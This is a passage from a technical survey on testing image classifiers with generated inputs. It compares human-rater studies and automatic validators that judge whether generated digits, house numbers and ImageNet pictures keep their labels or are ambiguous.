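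This complicates the survey of house numbers, which are also 32 × 32 pixels. The two raters disagreed about validity for 24% to 32% of the house numbers, depending on the test generator, but for only 1% to 7% of the MNIST digits. Riccio and Tonella suspect that low resolution made the house numbers hard to recognise. Researchers could check this by mixing real house numbers into the same survey and measuring how often raters disagree about them. Tramèr and colleagues did something similar by leaving half of the digits they showed raters unaltered. A single obvious image can't serve the same purpose, because researchers choose it for being easy.

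Expertise matters more for photographs than for digits. Nearly every adult can read digits, but the classes in the HyNeA survey included great white sharks and tiger sharks, and electric rays and stingrays. If a search turns a tiger shark into a great white, a rater who can't tell them apart may still answer "Yes" when asked whether the image shows a tiger shark. The label is then recorded as preserved, and the classifier's correct answer looks like a failure. Asking about the predicted class as well would reveal the problem, because the same rater would probably answer "Yes" to both questions.

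### Crowds as oracles for ordinary programs

Software testers had already tried using crowds as oracles for conventional programs. In *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser (2013) used a tool that writes tests by recording what a program does, so if the program is faulty, the test records the fault as correct behaviour. For a faulty stack (a simple store of items), the tool might write a test that expects a new, empty stack not to be empty. The researchers gave such tests to Mechanical Turk workers along with the program's documentation. Workers could accept, correct or recommend removing each expected result, or answer that the documentation didn't give enough information.

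The crowd could do this well, but its performance depended strongly on the workers' qualifications and on how clear the tests and documentation were. To qualify, workers had to check three short tests and score at least 60 out of 100. An image survey could screen raters the same way, for instance by asking them to sort real photographs of sharks before they rate generated ones. That would be a more relevant filter than an approval rate earned on other tasks.

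Pastore and colleagues also included a case where incomplete documentation made "not enough information" the correct answer, which let them check whether workers recognised a question with no definite answer. A survey of generated digits could include a few images known to divide people, and offer "could be more than one digit" as a separate answer from "not a digit". Raters who never choose the first answer for those images are probably guessing, or seeing only one of the possible digits.

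For most of the programs, the researchers could use the documentation to mark a worker's answer as correct or wrong, but there is no such reference for whether a particular shape is a 4 or a 9. When half of a careful crowd says 9 and nearly half says 4, neither group has made a mistake that better workers or a larger sample would correct.

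## How many reported failures are genuine?

Maryam and colleagues showed people 1,819 images that their benchmark had reported as failures. The raters agreed that 1,177 were valid, and 634 of those, or 35% of the 1,819, still counted as showing the expected label (the totals are sums of the published counts). The share ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the task, the generator and the step size, so 35% is a poor guide for any one tester.

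Calling these 634 images confirmed failures is safer than calling them genuine failures, because only two raters judged each image, and they can agree on an ambiguous image by chance.

### Fives and pizzas

Riccio and Tonella made a similar comparison earlier, with 220 raters and five test generators. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations (the method by Dunn and colleagues that changes the values inside a generator) both search with a generative model. DLFuzz adds faint noise to the pixels of a real image, and DeepXplore brightens, darkens or covers parts of it. DeepJanus moves pen strokes. Each tool supplied 100 reported failures on MNIST and 100 on photographs of house numbers. All except DeepJanus, which can't handle ImageNet photographs, also supplied 20 on ImageNet.

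The table gives the published percentage of images that kept their label, among those agreed to be valid. The brackets give the number of confirmed failures out of everything the tool reported, calculated from that percentage and the number of valid images.

| Tool | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD | 58% (56 of 100) | 9% (6 of 100) | 83% (5 of 20) |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% (50 of 100) | 46% (28 of 100) | 100% (20 of 20) |
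| DLFuzz | 99% (98 of 100) | 50% (35 of 100) | 95% (19 of 20) |
| DeepXplore | 92% (69 of 100) | 79% (41 of 100) | 94% (17 of 20) |
| DeepJanus | 93% (89 of 100) | 9% (4 of 100) | – |

The two figures in a cell can differ widely. The raters agreed that only 6 of SINVAD's 20 ImageNet images were valid, and its 83% is a share of those 6. A tester who received all 20 images would therefore have had 5 confirmed failures.

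Across all three datasets, the raters confirmed 165 of the 440 failures from the two latent-space tools (38%) and 372 of the 640 from the other three tools (58%). The difference comes mostly from MNIST, where moving pen strokes or altering pixels usually left the digit readable as a 5, but searching a latent space often didn't.

SINVAD's house numbers are the most striking case. Of its 100 reported failures, 67 were valid, 7 invalid and 26 disputed. Only about 6 of the valid images still showed the expected 5; one of the others, for instance, had become a 1. So only about 6 of the 100 reports were clearly genuine failures. Even if all 26 disputed images were really fives that one rater had misread, the total would be only about 32.

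The house-number images are part of the problem because they are small and often blurred. DLFuzz offers a comparison because its noise is meant to be barely visible. People still saw the expected digit in 98 of its 100 MNIST images, but in only 35 of its house-number images. Noise that faint can hardly change what digit an image shows, so many of the other house numbers were probably hard to read before DLFuzz altered them. Some may have become unreadable afterward, since DLFuzz doesn't limit how much noise can build up. But SINVAD's 6 is far below 35, so low resolution can't be the whole explanation.

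DeepJanus, which doesn't use a latent space, did even worse on house numbers. It turns each photograph into a black-and-white outline, which people often failed to recognise as a house number and seldom read as a 5. A method's results on one dataset are not a reliable guide to its results on another.

Riccio and Tonella suggest that SINVAD did badly because it lets the generator's internal values go outside the range seen in training, while Feature Perturbations keeps them inside it. The ImageNet results fit this explanation quite well. Both tools used BigGAN to generate pizzas, and Feature Perturbations scored 20 out of 20 while SINVAD scored 5. The difference was almost entirely in whether people recognised anything in the images, which is what we'd expect if SINVAD was pushing BigGAN outside its training range. The explanation works less well for lost labels. On MNIST, Feature Perturbations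 did slightly worse than SINVAD. On house numbers, SINVAD produced more valid images than Feature Perturbations (67 against 61) but still lost nearly all the labels.

Every search on digits started from a 5 and every ImageNet search from a pizza, to limit computation. The 58% for SINVAD on MNIST therefore applies only to fives, and the rate may differ for other digits. Song and colleagues found that people recognised a requested 1 only about half the time, but the other digits about nine times in ten. With only 20 images, a perfect score on ImageNet is compatible with a true rate of about 85%.

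### Three generators and five tasks

The benchmark by Maryam and colleagues is better suited to comparing generators because it uses the same search loop for all of them. They ran it on MNIST, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas), with two starting step sizes, and recruited 364 raters. The table combines the results for both step sizes and shows confirmed failures out of all reported failures.

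| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 38 of 103 (37%) | 47 of 104 (45%) | 18 of 131 (14%) | 103 of 338 (30%) |
| House numbers | 15 of 99 (15%) | 20 of 119 (17%) | 19 of 161 (12%) | 54 of 379 (14%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 71 (13%) | 9 of 115 (8%) | 66 of 165 (40%) | 84 of 351 (24%) |
| Teddy bears | 18 of 28 (64%) | 46 of 170 (27%) | 85 of 173 (49%) | 149 of 371 (40%) |
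| Pizzas | 36 of 50 (72%) | 80 of 186 (43%) | 128 of 144 (89%) | 244 of 380 (64%) |
| All five | 116 of 351 (33%) | 202 of 694 (29%) | 316 of 774 (41%) | 634 of 1,819 (35%) |

Maryam and colleagues publish label preservation as a share of valid images, which makes the results look better than a share of all reported failures would. For the VAE on MNIST with the larger step, they give 49%, which is 36 of 73 valid images, but the search had reported 99 failures, so the confirmed share is 36%. For the diffusion model on house numbers with the larger step, they give 18%, but the raters confirmed 4 of 95 reported failures. The best run was the diffusion model on pizzas with the smaller step, where the raters confirmed 65 of 71. The differences between these runs are too large to be sampling noise, since even with a generous margin of error the first is below 50%, the second is about 10% or less,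 and the third is above 80%.

The 35% gives more weight to runs with more reports, but this makes little difference. If each of the 30 combinations of task, generator and step size counts equally, the average is 37%. The raters confirmed more than half of the failures in only 8 of the 30 combinations. Seven of those were on ImageNet classes, and the other was a GAN run on MNIST with 8 failures in total.

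### Counting failures rewards the wrong generator

Researchers often rank test generators by how many misclassified images they find. Maryam and colleagues use this measure to conclude that diffusion models are the most effective. On MNIST with the smaller step, the diffusion model produced 44 reported failures, the GAN 8 and the VAE 4. The human check confirmed 6 of the diffusion model's failures, 5 of the GAN's and 2 of the VAE's.

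On house numbers with the larger step, the ranking turns upside down between the diffusion model and the GAN:

| Generator | Reported failures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 95 | 4 |
| GAN | 83 | 15 |
| VAE | 66 | 8 |

Strange images easily cause a classifier to fail, so a generator can get a high raw failure count because its images are bad.

The diffusion model is much better on photographs. With the larger step on CIFAR-10, it produced 37 confirmed failures and the GAN produced 5. The paper's text gives the advantage as up to 32 times, but these counts give about 7 times. Maryam and colleagues think low-resolution digits have too little detail for the diffusion process. The diffusion model's earlier training on colour pictures probably matters too, since they trained the smaller GANs and VAEs for digits from scratch.

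Differences in generation time further complicate the comparison. The diffusion model took 0.96 seconds on average to make an MNIST image, and the VAE took 0.00027 seconds. With the larger step, the diffusion search ran for about 27 rounds of 25 images on each of 87 seeds and found 12 confirmed failures. At that average speed, it spent roughly 78 minutes generating images for every confirmed failure, while the VAE spent just over a second.

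Even on CIFAR-10, where the diffusion model did much better, the same calculation gives about 26 minutes per confirmed failure for the diffusion model and 12 seconds for the VAE. But someone would have to look at about ten VAE images to find one confirmed failure, compared with two or three from the diffusion model. A tester who has little computing power but whose raters can check many images might reasonably choose the VAE, despite its lower success rate.

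### Why the rates differ so much

The five tasks differed most in validity, meaning how often the raters agreed that an image showed anything relevant. They agreed on 92% of the pizzas and 86% of the teddy bears, but only 60% of the MNIST digits, 49% of the CIFAR-10 images and 35% of the house numbers. Among the valid images, label preservation was much more even, at between 41% and 51% for every task except pizza, which reached 70%, and teddy bears were no more likely than MNIST digits to have kept their label. So house numbers did worst mainly because the raters couldn't agree that they were house numbers, and teddy bears did well mainly because the raters recognised some object on the form.

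The survey form may account for some of the difference in validity. Raters of ImageNet pictures chose from a short list that always contained the expected class. Seeing "teddy bear" on the list makes it easier to identify a brown furry blob, whereas a list of ten digits gives a rater less help in identifying a smudge.

The confirmation rate varies by class even when the dataset and the classifier stay the same. People confirmed 89% of the diffusion model's pizzas and 49% of its teddy bears, and the GAN also did better on pizzas. One possible reason is that real pizzas vary so much. A search can rearrange the toppings, change the crust and alter the lighting, and the result is still a pizza, whereas a teddy bear that loses its face may be just another soft toy. Maryam and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they adapted a separate diffusion model to each class, so one model could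 be better than the other.

The VAE's high rates on ImageNet look like a selection effect. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears before the search began, and the program discarded the rest. With the larger step, the search fooled the classifier on all 14 after an average of 1.4 rounds. These pictures must have been close to the decision boundary from the start, probably because the VAE had blurred them, so a tiny change was enough and people still saw a teddy bear. The classifier's mistakes were genuine, but they were mistakes about blurry pictures, and the VAE produced only 18 confirmed failures from 200 attempts, compared with 85 for the diffusion model.

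With the GAN and the diffusion model, an image may also have lacked a clear label before the search started, as with the 28% of BigGAN's unaltered pictures that people rejected in the experiment by Dunn and colleagues. The benchmark wrongly counts such an image as having lost its label during the search. This doesn't change how many reported failures are genuine, but it does change where a developer should look for a remedy, because smaller search steps can't fix a seed that had no clear label to begin with.

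If the earlier argument about decision boundaries is right, a more accurate classifier should have a smaller share of genuine failures. The benchmark results fit this only loosely. The ImageNet classifier had the lowest accuracy (75%) and the highest share of confirmed failures, but the raters confirmed fewer failures for the house-number classifier (95% accurate) than for the MNIST one (over 99%). The tasks differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence either way. Riccio and Tonella's older experiment is a much better test because it compared a strong and a weak classifier on the same digits.

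The two surveys also differ widely on what looks like the same case. In both, BigGAN generated the pizzas and the classifier belonged to the VGG family. Raters confirmed all 20 pizzas from Feature Perturbations but only 80 of 186 from the benchmark's GAN, a gap too large to be due to chance. The search methods differ, since Feature Perturbations changes values inside the generator and the benchmark changes the latent vector that goes into it. The questionnaires differ too. The benchmark's has a longer list of answers, which gives a rater who doubts a pizza more ways to call it something else. It is impossible to tell how much each difference contributes to the gap.

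### Do larger steps lose more labels?

In the benchmark's totals, the raters confirmed 271 of 715 failures (38%) with the smaller starting step and 363 of 1,104 (33%) with the larger one. These totals seem at first to contradict the finding by Maryam and colleagues that the larger step did no clear extra harm.

The drop comes from the mix of tasks. With the larger step, reported failures rose from 56 to 282 on MNIST and from 135 to 244 on house numbers. Both tasks have below-average rates at either step size, so their larger share of the failures pulls the overall rate down. If each task counts equally, the average is 34.5% with the smaller step and 34.1% with the larger one. The rate rose for MNIST and teddy bears and fell for the other three tasks.

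One exception is the diffusion model on house numbers, where confirmed failures fell from 15 of 66 to 4 of 95. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop that large in any of 15 such comparisons.

The benefit of the larger step also depends on the task. On MNIST, confirmed failures rose from 13 to 90. On house numbers, the larger step gave testers 109 more reported failures to check, but the number confirmed stayed at 27.

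### The Mimicry survey

Weißl and colleagues asked people about images that Mimicry, SINVAD and DeepJanus generated while searching for the decision boundary. Only some of the images were misclassified, so the results don't show what share of reported failures are genuine. But the researchers also recorded how often people saw the target class, the one on the other side of the boundary. The two larger surveys don't report what people saw instead of the expected class.

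The results for Mimicry on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet appeared earlier. These are the results for the other two datasets, with the rival tools:

| Dataset and tool | Seed's class | Target class | Another class of the task | No class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, Mimicry | 42% | 28% | 25% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, SINVAD | 27% | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| Fashion-MNIST, DeepJanus | 27% | 21% | 34% | 18% |
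| House numbers, Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 30% | 14% |
| House numbers, SINVAD | 13% | 23% | 31% | 33% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 38% | 21% |

(The fourth column is what remains of the published validity after subtracting the two before it. This treats each answer as naming one class, although raters could tick several. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

On house numbers, most of SINVAD's images again lost their seed's label, which is some evidence that the earlier survey's result of 6 out of 100 wasn't just due to starting from fives. The two surveys also agree on MNIST, where people recognised the seed's digit in 69% of cases for DeepJanus and 36% for SINVAD. However, with ten images per tool and dataset, one odd image can change a result by ten percentage points.

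On ImageNet, people named the seed's class in 24% of answers for SINVAD's images, compared with 19% for Mimicry's. Weißl and colleagues attribute the difference to SINVAD mostly blurring the original photograph, which leaves enough of it for people to name the animal. A tool can easily preserve labels by changing very little, and one that returned its seeds unchanged would score close to 100% without finding any failures.

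Even with the target class recorded, these averages can't separate ambiguous images from label-changed ones. For Mimicry on MNIST, 46% of answers named the seed's class and 42% named the target. Ten images that each divided people about evenly would produce similar figures, but so would five clear examples of one digit and five of the other. Only the ambiguous set would be useful for boundary testing.

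### HyNeA and the "Unsure" answer

In their survey, which offered the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unsure", Weissl and colleagues report label preservation of 0.787 for HyNeA, 0.463 for GIFTbench (the diffusion version of the benchmark above) and 0.287 for Mimicry.

These scores seem to include half a point for every "Unsure". Twenty people rated ten HyNeA images each, which makes 200 answers, and 2.5% of them, or 5, were "Unsure". If another 155 were "Yes" and 40 were "No", then scoring "Unsure" as 0.5 gives a mean of 0.7875 and a standard deviation of 0.401, which match the published figures. The same rule also reproduces the mean and the standard deviation for the other two tools, which would be quite a coincidence if they had used some other rule. The actual answers would then be:

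| Tool | Images | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 20 | 77.5% | 20% | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 4 | 42.5% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 20 | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% |

The correction is small, at one percentage point for HyNeA and about four for the others. Still, it is odd to count doubt as half a success when it is also reported separately as an ambiguity score. If everyone answered "Unsure" on a set of ambiguous images, label preservation would be 50%.

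HyNeA caused a misclassification every time, so its 77.5% can be read as the share of votes that confirmed a reported failure, roughly twice the rate for the benchmark as a whole. HyNeA also changes its images least. They scored between 0.74 and 0.78 against their originals on multi-scale SSIM, compared with 0.35 to 0.57 for GIFTbench and about 0.2 for Mimicry. The tools rank in the same order on label preservation, so HyNeA's explicit penalty on changing the image may explain much of its advantage there.

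The comparison is still rough. GIFTbench contributed only four pictures, two of pizzas and two of teddy bears, while HyNeA and Mimicry covered ten classes, including several kinds of shark and ray. In the original benchmark, people confirmed 67% of the diffusion model's failures on those same two classes, so GIFTbench's rate on these four pictures may be low by chance. To make the comparison fair, Weissl and colleagues also replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, so they tested Mimicry on a task it wasn't designed for. HyNeA's rate is based on only 20 images and could easily be 15 or 20 points higher or lower on another set.

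In a further survey from 2026, Chen and colleagues collected 1,069 answers from 69 people while testing Detect. They used the answers to check how well vision-language models judge features and relabel boundary images, but they don't report how many of those images kept their original label.

### What happened to the other two thirds

The 1,819 failures in the benchmark fall into three groups of similar size. People confirmed 634 of them. For another 543, both raters assigned the image one of the task's classes, but it didn't count as keeping its label. The remaining 642 were either rejected by both raters or disputed between them, and the published counts don't separate those two cases.

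Many of the 642 may well be disputed. In the survey by Riccio and Tonella, the raters disagreed about the validity of 166 images and agreed that only 95 were invalid. A disputed image could be ambiguous, invalid, or a valid digit that one rater misjudged.

The 543 valid but unconfirmed images are just as hard to sort. Suppose an image kept its label only if both raters chose the expected class. All 543 may have clearly changed class, in which case the benchmark produced hundreds of label-changed images and no ambiguous ones among the valid images. Or they may have come from a larger set of images that split people evenly between the expected class and one other. Two raters would both choose the expected class a quarter of the time, so it would take about 724 such images to leave 543 unconfirmed. The other 181 would have been counted as confirmed failures. In that case, no label would have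 clearly changed, and the number of genuine failures would be 453, or 25% of all reports.

Both explanations fit the published counts perfectly, but they call for different remedies. If the labels have clearly changed, a developer can correct them and use the images as training data, but if people are split, there is no correct label. The truth is presumably a mixture of the two, in proportions that can't be determined from two votes per image.

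The confirmed failures also leave out real mistakes counted among the lost labels, where people see a class that is neither the expected label nor the classifier's answer. The house numbers made by Mimicry suggest that these mistakes could be common. The search had balanced the classifier between two digits, but about 30% of people's answers named some other digit. If most people did that for an image, the classifier would have been wrong whichever of the two digits it chose. Maryam and colleagues, and Riccio and Tonella before them, asked raters to name the class, so the answers needed to count these mistakes should already exist. Counting them would only require comparing each answer with the classifier's prediction as well as with the expected label.

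## Can automatic checks find ambiguous or label-changed images?

Existing automatic checks are poor at finding ambiguous or label-changed images. Most test whether an image resembles the training data, so a clear 4 can pass even when the tester expected a 9. A few newer checks test whether the correct label has changed, and one agrees with people most of the time. How well it handles images that people disagree about is unknown, because studies of this kind usually discard those images or make the raters settle on one label.

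### Two validators that rebuild the image

A validator is a program that accepts or rejects generated images without human input. Riccio and Tonella compared two validators with human raters. Both validators use a VAE trained on the same images as the classifier under test. The VAE should copy familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the validator rejects an image when the VAE's copy differs too much from it.

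The first check is distribution-aware input validation (DAIV), from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021). Its decoder reconstructs the image, giving a mean and a spread for each pixel. The image's fidelity score falls if the reconstruction is inaccurate or the spread is wide. To set the score threshold, the tester chooses an anomaly dataset of pictures that don't belong to the task. The program scores these and ordinary pictures, then picks the threshold with the best F-measure, which combines precision and recall. Riccio and Tonella used clothing as the anomalies for MNIST, CIFAR-10 photographs for house numbers, and celebrity faces for ImageNet. The MNIST threshold is therefore tuned to tell digits from clothing, which is much easier than telling a clear 4 from a shape between 4 and 9.

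The second is SelfOracle, originally built for self-driving cars, which needs no anomaly dataset. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve over positive numbers, to the VAE's errors on the training images. The tester picks an acceptable rate of false alarms, α, and the program finds the threshold τ for which

P(error > τ) = α.

Riccio and Tonella set α to 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject only about one ordinary image in 10,000.

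### What 78% agreement means

On average, the validators agreed with the raters about validity 78% of the time. SelfOracle scored 83% on MNIST, 76% on house numbers and 87% on ImageNet, and DAIV scored 67%, 70% and 87% on the same datasets. These figures exclude every image whose validity the raters disagreed about.

People judged most of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have scored about 88% by the same method, which is higher than the 78%. In the published counts, the raters agreed that 95 images were invalid and 819 were valid. DAIV rejected 40 of the invalid images and 216 of the valid ones. SelfOracle rejected 29 of the invalid images and 107 of the valid ones.

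Many of the wrongly rejected images were digits with noise or extra light. Both raters saw a digit in 99 of DLFuzz's MNIST images, and DAIV rejected 59 of those. Of the 75 DeepXplore images that both raters recognised as digits, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60, yet both validators accepted all 18 that the raters had called invalid. Riccio and Tonella point out that ordinary MNIST digits have a plain black background, so the VAE reproduces any other background badly, even when the digit is easy to read.

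On ImageNet the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted all 80 images, including some that people saw as a meaningless patchwork. Riccio and Tonella attribute this to ImageNet's variety, from which the VAE learns to reproduce almost any texture or edge. It can then rebuild an image whose parts are all familiar but don't form an object.

The results are worst for the two tools that search a latent space, SINVAD and Feature Perturbations. SelfOracle accepted all 440 of their images, and DAIV rejected 14. The raters agreed that 26 of the 440 were invalid, but neither validator rejected any of those 26.

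We can also work out from the published counts that SelfOracle accepted all 71 disputed images from the two latent-space tools, and DAIV accepted 68. In these images, one rater named a class and the other said that the image showed none. Such disputes are the closest thing to ambiguity in the counts, though they aren't quite the same as a split between 4 and 9. The validators did no better with lost labels. Both accepted all 100 of SINVAD's house-number images, although only about 6 still clearly showed the expected 5.

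### A likely image can have an unclear label

A more accurate validator of this type would still miss many ambiguous images. Reconstruction error is a rough stand-in for p(x), the density of the training data around image x. Ambiguity depends on p(y|x), the probability of each label once we have the image. The two are related by

p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y) / p(x),

where p(x|y) is the density of x among images of class y. Dividing by p(x) removes the overall density, so an image can be common or rare and still have the same label probabilities.

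Here are three invented images for a task with equal numbers of 4s and 9s. The densities are in arbitrary units.

| Image | Density among 4s | Density among 9s | p(x) | Probability of a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical 4 | 100 | 0.1 | 50 | 99.9% |
| A clean shape halfway between 4 and 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| A strange but clear 4 | 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 99.5% |

Any threshold on p(x) that rejects the halfway shape also rejects the strange 4. Rejecting both leaves a tester worse off, because strange but clear digits are the images most likely to expose real failures.

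Checking density helps when two classes look very different. A cross between a 6 and a 7 probably resembles neither, so its density may be low enough for a validator to reject it. But SINVAD's search succeeded much less often between 6 and 7 than between 4 and 9, so its output probably contains few images that are this easy to reject.

A label-changed image is even harder to catch this way. If a 9 has turned into a typical 4, p(x) is correctly high, because it doesn't depend on the label the tester expected. Maryam and colleagues left such validators out of their benchmark partly for this reason.

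There is a further problem when the generator is also a VAE. Suppose its decoder D turns a latent vector z into the image x = D(z). If the encoder E recovers roughly the same vector, decoding it again gives

D(E(x)) ≈ D(z) = x,

and the reconstruction error is close to zero whatever x shows. The validator is a separate VAE, so this doesn't apply exactly. But it learned from the same pictures, and is likely to find the same shapes easy to copy. SINVAD's digits and house numbers come from a VAE, and SelfOracle accepted all 200 of them.

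SelfOracle also accepted every image from Feature Perturbations, which uses GANs, so the shared design can't be the whole explanation. Any generator that has learned the training data well will produce images that resemble it.

### Limits on the latent vector

Testers can also build the check into the search. Clamping, the limit on latent values that Maryam and colleagues use, is meant to prevent unrealistic images, but it can't keep a search inside one class. If the vectors for a clear 4 and a clear 9 both lie within the permitted ranges, so does every vector on the straight line between them, and the search can move from one digit to the other without clamping changing any latent value.

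Truncation is a stronger restriction. It pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with 0 < ψ ≤ 1.

At ψ = 1 the vector does not change, and at ψ = 0.6 it is 40% closer to the average. Images near the average tend to look more typical, but they vary less because the difference between any two vectors is also multiplied by ψ.

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco tested truncation with Mimicry and a GAN. Their program truncates a source image's vector, mixes it with the vector of a rival class, and looks for the least mixing that changes the classifier's prediction. For each setting, two people judged whether each of 25 resulting boundary images was a valid example of its source class. This question tests the label as well as validity. The table shows how many of the 25 they accepted, with the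 average LPIPS distance between accepted images in brackets. A higher distance means more variety.

| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.8 | ψ = 0.6 | ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 (0.194) | 16 (0.215) | 20 (0.152) | 17 (0.143) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23 (0.240) | 25 (0.173) | 24 (0.166) | 25 (0.170) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (0.424) | 16 (0.400) | 17 (0.383) | 16 (0.338) |

The improvement on MNIST, from 11 to 20, is large. A gap that big would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, but 0.6 was the best of five truncation levels, which makes a chance result more likely than that figure suggests. On CIFAR-10 the rise from 13 to 17 could easily be chance, and on Fashion-MNIST there was almost no room to improve. Variety was lower at 0.6 on all three datasets.

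Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which lowers ψ step by step for each seed until the image passes an automatic screen. On MNIST, people accepted 15 of its 25 images, and variety was higher than without truncation (0.252). It needed 161 seeds, compared with 455 at a fixed ψ of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, it did no better than no truncation, with 13 images accepted.

We don't know how many of the accepted images were ambiguous. The two annotators knew the source class, could answer only yes or no, and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Someone asked whether a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 is a valid 4 might reasonably say yes, and might have said yes just as readily if asked whether it is a valid 9.

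### Screening seeds with the classifier under test

The automatic screen in that study relies on the classifier under test. A seed passes if the classifier predicts the requested class with high enough confidence and a large enough margin over the runner-up class. The screen also requires the altered image to stay close to its source in SSIM and L2 distance.

Using the classifier under test to choose seed images is circular, because the tester relies on it to identify good examples of each class while looking for its mistakes. If the classifier confidently labels an unreadable scribble as a 9, the scribble becomes a seed with the expected label 9. If it misclassifies a clear but unusual 9, the program discards the image, even though it has already exposed a real failure.

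Merabishvili and colleagues show an MNIST example in which the classifier was wrong about both the seed and the final image. People rejected the untruncated seed, but the classifier assigned it the requested class. At ψ = 0.55 the image became a digit that people accepted, and the classifier's label changed. The final image looks like a genuine failure, but the seed passed the screen because the classifier had mislabeled it.

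The benchmark discards seeds when the classifier's prediction differs from their label, which creates a milder version of the same problem. The rule sets no minimum confidence, so unusual digits that the classifier classifies correctly but with low confidence can still serve as seeds. Screening with a different classifier would remove the direct circularity, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes.

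### Asking other classifiers

A second classifier can also check the reported failures. If it labels an image as the expected 9 and the classifier under test labels it as a 4, the reported failure is more credible.

In the earlier example of 100 reported failures with an expected label of 9, 40 images are clear 9s, 20 are clear 4s and 40 split people evenly. If the second classifier outputs 9 for 90% of the clear 9s, 5% of the clear 4s and half of the split images, it confirms 57 reports, of which 36 (63%) are genuine failures. This is better than the original 40%, but 20 of the confirmed reports are still ambiguous, because a classifier that has to choose one class will often choose the expected one for an ambiguous image.

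The 90% is a plausible figure, given how often other classifiers agreed with people in the study by Song and colleagues.

The tester could instead require five classifiers to agree on 9. If their answers were independent, only about one of the 40 split images would pass, along with 24 of the 40 clear 9s. Nearly all the confirmed reports would be genuine, but the tester would lose 16 real failures. If all five always gave the same answer, they would be no more useful than one. Classifiers trained on the same labelled digits will fall somewhere between these two cases, and the tester can't tell where without human labels.

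Disagreement among classifiers is also a doubtful sign of ambiguity. The digit study by Wei and colleagues showed that the images a classifier is unsure about can be quite different from the ones people disagree about.

### Validators that learn from people

In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained a validator directly on human judgments. They added more ImageNet pictures to the images and ratings from Riccio and Tonella's study, for a total of 480 images. DeepNaqqal is an image classifier with a new final layer that outputs "valid" or "invalid". Its best version uses VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and trains only the new layer.

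DeepNaqqal agreed with people on 98% of the MNIST images, 86% of the house numbers and 96% of the ImageNet pictures. SelfOracle agreed with them on 83%, 76% and 94% of the same images. Accepting every image as valid would match the original ratings for 96% of the MNIST digits and 81% of the house numbers, so DeepNaqqal probably improves on that by a few percentage points.

The comparison on SINVAD's images is the most relevant to latent-space search. Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal only on images from the other tools, as if SINVAD were new. They also asked three general-purpose image-reading models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and the openly available LLaVA) whether each picture was valid. The first row is calculated from the original ratings.

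| Validator | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every image | 100% | 91% | – |
| DeepNaqqal | 98% | 83% | 77% |
| DAIV | 98% | 91% | 77% |
| SelfOracle | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 68% | 48% |
| LLaVA | 45% | 39% | 77% |

No validator did better than accepting every image on the digits or house numbers. Training on SINVAD's own images raised DeepNaqqal to 92% on house numbers and 86% on ImageNet, though these figures come from a smaller test set. A tester who plans to use one generator for a long time could therefore benefit from having people rate some of its output first.

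DeepNaqqal doesn't check whether an image's label has changed. A 5 that has become a perfect 1 counts as valid, so rejecting it would be an error. The training data also leave out the disputed images, and all the searches started from a 5 or a pizza. But the approach could work for labels. The raters named a class whenever they saw one, so a similar network could learn to predict their answers or, with enough votes per image, the share of people who would give each answer. Wei and colleagues successfully trained a classifier on human answers, which suggests that a network can learn something about which digits people disagree on.

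Another option is to let the program decide the easy cases and pass the rest to a person. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, did this with HiL-TV, which works on pairs of images, an original and its altered version. The steps are:

1. **Measure.** The program compares the two images with 13 measures, including SSIM and a VAE's reconstruction error.
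2. **Predict.** A small classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the alteration is acceptable. The program keeps predictions above a confidence threshold that the tester sets.
3. **Ask.** When no confident predictions remain, a person labels a random batch of the other pairs.
4. **Retrain.** The classifier learns from all the pairs labelled so far, and the program returns to step 2.

HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97% on two datasets. One came from a power-grid inspection company, which had added artificial fog, rain and snow to its photographs. With the same amount of human labelling, the active-learning loop raised average accuracy by 7.5%.

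That is a good result for Ghobari and colleagues' purpose, which was to detect snow so thick or so badly drawn that the picture is useless. Checking labels after a latent-space search is a different problem, because the 13 measures describe how much a picture changed, and a small change can turn a 4 into a 9. The program also sends images to a person only when its classifier has low confidence, so nobody reviews an ambiguous digit that the classifier labels with high confidence. Step 4 then includes the program's accepted predictions in the training data, along with any early mistakes made with high confidence.

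For generated digits, a tester could keep the loop but have several people label each uncertain image and store all their votes. The tester could also have people label a random sample of the confident cases to estimate how many ambiguous images the program misses.

### Vision-language models as judges of the label

The general-purpose models in the DeepNaqqal study judged only whether an image was valid, and they had no examples to learn from. GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected about 73 of the 99 noisy MNIST images from DLFuzz in which both raters recognised a digit. Newer models may well do better, and asking which digit an image shows might also work better than asking whether it is a valid digit.

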